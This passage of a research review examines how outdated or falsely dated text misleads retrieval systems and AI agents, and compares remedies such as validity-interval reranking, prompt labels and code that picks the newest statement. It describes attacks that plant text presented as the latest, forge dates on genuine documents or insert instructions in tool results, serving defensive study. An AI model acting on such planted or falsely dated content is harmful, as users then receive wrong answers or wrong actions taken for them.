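Neither Xu and colleagues' review of 135 works nor *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes only the date of a genuine document. *ContextNest* (2026) tests what it calls a stale-version attack, in which a search returns archived versions alongside current ones, but the researchers wrote the archived versions themselves and did not falsify any dates.

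Ahmed and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of such an attack. When they gave their reranker incorrect dates, it never selected the up-to-date document. They didn't test whether a person or a program could spot the false dates, so it is plausible but untested that genuine text with a false date is harder to detect than invented text.

An experiment with AI agents in *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this. The agents received real, unaltered tool results that no longer applied. In one case, an agent had to cancel order 2941 but received the status of order 1837, and it cancelled the wrong order. Across eight models, 65% of such mix-ups between tasks ended in an error, ranging from 2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

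Outdated results were harder to reject than results about the wrong thing. In a file-sharing task, Qwen3.8-Max never made an error when the result concerned a different file, but always made one when it concerned the right file and was out of date. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 ignored instructions planted in a tool's result, but still made errors when they received a genuine result in the wrong context.

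Zhi and colleagues also showed GPT-5.5 how old the results were. This reduced the error rate from 100% to 60% for very old results but made no difference for newer ones. Each rate is approximate because it comes from about ten runs. The ages were accurate in this test, and an attacker who could falsify them would probably remove that limited benefit.

### Laboratory attacks and real cases

All the success rates for planted text come from laboratory experiments. Lu and colleagues did not put any of their texts into a public search engine or a commercial system, where a real attacker would have to get a text into a much larger collection and past any checks on new documents.

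There is good evidence that publishers re-date old pages, but weak evidence that this changes AI answers outside the laboratory. None of these studies documents a case in which someone deceived a working AI system by planting a text presented as the latest or by putting a false date on a genuine old one. Because the studies were experiments and research reviews that did not search for incidents, they provide little evidence of how often such attacks occur.

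Zhi and colleagues cite two real software faults that could give agents genuine information in the wrong context. The first let data from one conversation affect tool calls in another, and the second could send a correct response to the wrong client. Both were bugs rather than attacks, and neither involved a false date. The 2008 United Airlines story did involve a false date, but only by accident.

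## What reduces the error

A system can deal with outdated text when it stores the text, when it searches, when it writes the prompt, or in code that resolves conflicts before the model reads anything. These remedies depend on information the system may not have, such as a correct date or a correct match between two statements, and some do harm when that information is wrong.

### Correcting the record

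The most direct remedy is to fix the outdated text. If the shop wrote on its old refund page that the 30 days apply only to purchases made until 30 June 2025, the page would be safe to retrieve. Deleting the page would also stop the error, but then the customer who bought her coat on 25 June 2025 couldn't find the rule that applies to her.

Deletion had a drawback in coding projects too. When Mehtiyev and colleagues removed an outdated test command from an instruction file, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed as many tool calls as it had with the outdated command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Editing that one line to correct the command avoided the extra work. But someone has to notice that the line is wrong, and the agents in that study never fixed it themselves.

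Memory software can retire old values automatically if it gives statements about the same fact the same key. In Deng and Sinchaisri's tests, a missed match left both values active, so a model could still choose correctly, but a false match could remove the current value. At a false-match rate of 5%, 6.1% of requests lost their current value, and at 20%, 22.5% did. Overly broad keys did more damage. When the software treated a person's "standup" and "sync" as the same meeting, the current value reached the prompt in only half of the requests.

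Four language models assigned keys to reworded messages and found more than 98% of the keys. They produced fewer clean prompts than a simple rule that found fewer keys, because they occasionally merged different facts. A prompt counted as clean if it contained the current value, no outdated value, and nothing about another person with the same name.

Better searching couldn't replace the work of retiring outdated facts. With correct keys, an ordinary word-matching search over the active facts produced clean prompts for 87.3% of requests, about the same as the researchers' own ranking method. When the same search also included retired facts, it produced clean prompts for 19.5%.

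### Searching by validity interval

A company can't retire pages on other people's websites, and it may need to keep old policies for old cases. Its search then has to find the version that applies. TimelyRAG, the method Nam and colleagues propose, first collects documents by similarity and then reranks them by their validity intervals. For a clause that holds from day s to day e, it measures how far away the date in the question is:

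Δ = 0 if the date falls between s and e, otherwise the number of days to the nearer of s and e

For the coat bought on 25 June 2025, the 30-day refund rule has a distance of 0 and the 14-day rule, which began on 1 July, has a distance of 6 days. For shoes bought on 30 November 2026, the 14-day rule has a distance of 0 and the 30-day rule has a distance of 518 days. The calculation therefore ranks the old page first for the coat and the new page first for the shoes, whereas a general preference for new or old documents would rank the same page first for both.

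The full method adds three further comparisons, which involve the time of the question and the time the document entered the database. It scales the total distance to a number z, which is 0 for the closest candidate and about 1 for the furthest, and then calculates:

compatibility = exp(−γ × z)

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × compatibility

Here γ sets how steeply compatibility falls with distance. The weight α is larger when the question names a date, especially a precise one. Since z is calculated only relative to the other candidates, the closest one gets a compatibility of 1 even if none of them was in force on the date in question.

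Nam and colleagues tested the method on 12,000 synthetic questions in Korean about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. The table gives a ranking score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the right documents appear nearer the top of the first five results.

| Method | Word-matching search | Meaning-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.209 | 0.178 |
| Adding the date to the query | 0.149 | 0.135 |
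| Discarding documents not in force | 0.168 | 0.139 |
| TimelyRAG | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| Discarding documents, with perfect date information | 0.332 | 0.277 |

Discarding documents that weren't in force gave the best results when the date information was perfect, but with rule-based dates it did worse than plain search. This is probably because a wrong date can make the filter discard the right document, while TimelyRAG only lowers the document's score. Prior and colleagues, who studied German statutes, recommended treating a law's period of validity as a hard constraint, but these results suggest doing so only where the periods are reliable.

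If a document doesn't state when it applies, TimelyRAG uses the date the document entered the database, which brings back the problem of misleading collection dates. The old refund page, fetched on 20 September 2026, would be dated 71 days from the shoe purchase instead of 518.

The benchmark suits the method because its rules usually state when they apply and its versions differ mainly in time. But on questions about past company policies, TimelyRAG lowered the word-matching search's score for the top ten results from 0.186 to 0.157. This may be because the additional comparisons favor documents added to the database close to the time of the question.

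Q-TIE concentrates on the dates in the question. As Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Q-TIE*, describe it, a small language model turns a phrase such as "four years prior to 2016" into a first and last month, here January and December 2012. Documents dated within or near that period get a higher time score, which the method combines with similarity:

score = similarity + λ × log(time score)

The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so a document from the wrong period drops sharply even if its wording fits well. The setting λ controls the strength of this penalty. But in Q-TIE's main tests, each document has only a timestamp, not the period during which its statements hold. Q-TIE can therefore find a text from the right time but can't detect whether a recently dated text is no longer true.

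Kim and colleagues tested the method with unreliable timestamps by replacing the correct ones with the range between the earliest and latest dates mentioned in each document. Simple questions named a year that also appeared in the document, and complex ones used phrases such as "as of". The table gives the share of questions for which the right document ranked first. All results use the same underlying search. TimeR4 is an earlier method that reranks documents by fixed rules about time.

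| Method | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| Q-TIE, correct timestamps | 93.9% | 84.1% |
| Q-TIE, estimated timestamps | 80.2% | 65.5% |
| TimeR4, correct timestamps | 65.6% | 57.7% |
| TimeR4, estimated timestamps | 62.7% | 45.7% |

On complex questions, the estimated timestamps reduced Q-TIE's advantage over the search alone from 24 points to 5, and TimeR4 did much worse than the search alone. The timestamp errors came from estimation and were not designed to favor the wrong document. False dates that consistently favor outdated texts would be a harder test, and Ahmed and colleagues' reranker failed completely when given them.

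### Labels and instructions in the prompt

If both the old and the current text reach the prompt, the software can still show the model how they differ. Hu and Ramachandran compared three ways of presenting the same conflict: leaving the stale and current items unmarked, giving each its source and timestamp, and removing the stale item. The table gives the accuracy of the four Qwen3 models.

| Model | Unmarked | Source and timestamp | Stale item removed |
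|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 4 billion | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Sources and timestamps helped every model, and the larger ones most. Dates also mislead the larger models most, and the same tendency can explain both results. A model that always chooses the later item will be right whenever the current item has the later date and wrong whenever the stale one does. A model that ignores dates will do equally well in both cases.

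The effect sizes fit this explanation. Labeling the items raised the accuracy of the two larger models by 53 and 54 points, and a misleading newer date had earlier raised their reliance on the stale note by 52 and 56 points. Both effects were smaller in the two smaller models. The comparison is rough, because the labels included the source as well as the date, and the margins of error on the gains reach 18 points.

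Dates in a prompt therefore help only if they show which statement is current. If the old refund page had a new "last updated" date because someone corrected a phone number, that date would make the outdated policy more convincing. Explaining what a date means may not be enough, since models in the experiment by Oh and colleagues followed collection dates even when told not to. Software that can't supply a meaningful date may do better to leave the field out. Software that knows when information starts or stops being valid should say so, although in earlier tests only the larger models used this reliably.

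Removing the stale item worked best, but the researchers could do this only because they had written the scenarios and knew which item was stale. A real system would have to identify the stale item first, which would leave the model little to do. The near-perfect scores therefore measure how well models do when the right item is removed, not how often software can identify it. If the software removed the current item by mistake, the model would have only the stale one, and models of all four sizes nearly always followed the stale item in that situation in the Benefit suite.

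Hu and Ramachandran also kept the stale note, dated one day later than the current item, and marked the current item as authoritative. This lowered reliance on the stale note by 42 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 33 in the 8-billion one, but by only 6 and 0 points in the two smaller models. Like removal, marking requires someone to know which item is current. Hu and Ramachandran did not test marking the wrong item, but models that respond strongly to a correct mark could also respond strongly to a false one.

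Telling models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made them rely more on the stale note. The wording may be part of the reason, because it leaves unclear whether recency or authority matters more when the stale note is newer but the current item is more authoritative.

### One sentence for coding agents

A much clearer instruction worked well for coding agents. Xu and Wu told the agent to follow the conventions in the existing code whenever the documentation conflicted with the code, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply. They added this sentence to the user's instruction file, which applies to all of the user's projects.

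| Measure | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI's choices that matched the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs in which Codex CLI rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

In all 160 runs with the sentence, the agents also reported the conflicts they found, which gives a team a list of lines to correct.

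The sentence gives agents no way to check which source is out of date. It is correct only when the code is current, as it was in all 40 projects. If a team has written down a new convention before changing its old code, the sentence would lead agents to copy the old convention. Xu and Wu did not measure this harm. Since the sentence moved 87% of all choices from one source to the other, the harm could be about as large as the benefit.

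A related experiment shows that a correct file is worth following. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that agents followed a written standard over contradicting code in all 39 trials, even when the standard led to worse code. According to the summary by Mehtiyev and colleagues, the agents chose the better implementation in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard recommended the worse practice. An agent that disregards a good standard could therefore choose the better implementation much less often, though Mohammadi and colleagues didn't test the sentence.

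Xu and Wu suggest distinguishing descriptions of the code from rules for the agent, which would reduce the error. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, so an agent can check it against the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and changes to the code can't make it outdated in the same way. A new convention that a team intends to adopt is also a rule, so the file should label it as one.

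### Letting code choose the newest statement

Software can also choose between versions so that the model doesn't have to. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) presents a simple method for a memory of numbered statements, where higher numbers are newer. Suppose a user asks where the weekly meeting is. Statement 12 puts the weekly meeting in Room A, statement 40 puts the budget meeting in Room C, and statement 87 puts the weekly meeting in Room B.

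1. A word-matching search retrieves the ten statements closest to the question, including these three.
2. A language model lists every statement that answers the question, with its number and its answer, but doesn't choose between them. It should return 12 with Room A and 87 with Room B, and leave out the budget meeting.
3. A line of ordinary code picks the highest number and returns Room B. If the list is empty, it returns "no answer".

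Reddy and Challaram tested this on a benchmark in which the newer statement contradicts a real-world fact, so a model's training favors the old answer. They used memories of four lengths, with 100 questions for each. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy.

| After the search | Average of four lengths | Longest memory |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists candidates, then a model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
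| The model lists candidates, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

With GPT-4o, the full method reached 93% on the longest memory. Published memory systems reached at most 54% on the same task, but they are built for general use and did not have this rule programmed in.

Most of the improvement came before the last step, in which code selected the answer. Using code instead of the model for that step added only 2 points on average and nothing on the longest memory. Models could usually pick the highest number from a short, clean list, but they did worse when they had to find the relevant statements, ignore what they had learned in training and apply the rule all at once. Listing the candidates may not explain all of the improvement, because the direct method also used a different prompt and a more random setting.

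Questions that require several facts in sequence remained hard. The method splits them into steps and settles the conflict at each step, so that an outdated answer doesn't carry over to the next. On the longest memory, it answered 27% of such questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini and 41% with GPT-4o, compared with at most 7% for any earlier system. Most failures began with a wrong answer at the first step.

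The method also depends on the question being about the current value. On 45 questions about updated facts in LongMemEval, where the statements had timestamps instead of numbers, it answered 26 correctly and the direct method answered 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One of the questions it got wrong was about the previous status, but the code returned the newest one.

The code also doesn't protect against false dates. If a stale note has the latest timestamp, code that picks the newest note will choose it every time, just as the 8-billion-parameter model did with the most convincing notes. The code's rule therefore has to use information that rereading a note or making a trivial edit can't change.

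### A record for the meeting room

The meeting that moved from Room A to Room B illustrates what such a record could look like, though the design is untested. In this version, the agent checks the team calendar when the user mentions Room B on 20 May, and finds that the move took effect on 1 May. On 2 September, the agent opens the minutes of a meeting held in March.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
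|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Weekly meeting in Room A | Weekly meeting in Room B | Weekly meeting in Room A |
| Source | User's remark | Team calendar | Minutes of 17 March |
| Observation time | 10 March 2026 | 20 May 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Valid from | Week of 2 March 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 17 March 2026 |
| Valid until | 30 April 2026 | Unknown | 17 March 2026 |
| Replacement link | Replaced by record 2 | Replaces record 1 | None |

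The observation time is the collection date, and it never changes the validity interval. The software converts "last week" to a date when it saves the user's remark, so a later summary can't shift it. Record 1 has no end date until the calendar supplies one. The minutes are evidence only for the day of the meeting they describe, so reading them in September doesn't extend their interval or reopen record 1.

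On 3 September, the user asks the agent to book the room for the meeting on 8 September. The software finds the three records and compares their intervals with the meeting date. Records 1 and 3 ended months earlier, so it passes only record 2 to the model, with the calendar as the source. It leaves out the unknown end date, because Panthi and colleagues found that an empty field made models more confident that a fact still held. Sorting the same records by observation time would have put Room A first. If the user asked where the team met in early April, the same comparison would select record 1.

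Record 2 may be outdated if there has been a move that nobody has told the agent about, so the agent should check the calendar again before it books. If the calendar lists Room C from 1 September, the software adds a fourth record, ends record 2 on 31 August and links the two. If a colleague's message mentions Room A without reporting a move, the agent should ask, because the colleague may be remembering the old room or may know about a move back to it.

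The check also guards against a failed match. If the software had filed the calendar entry under "team sync" instead of "weekly meeting", record 1 would have no end date, and Room A would still appear valid on 8 September.
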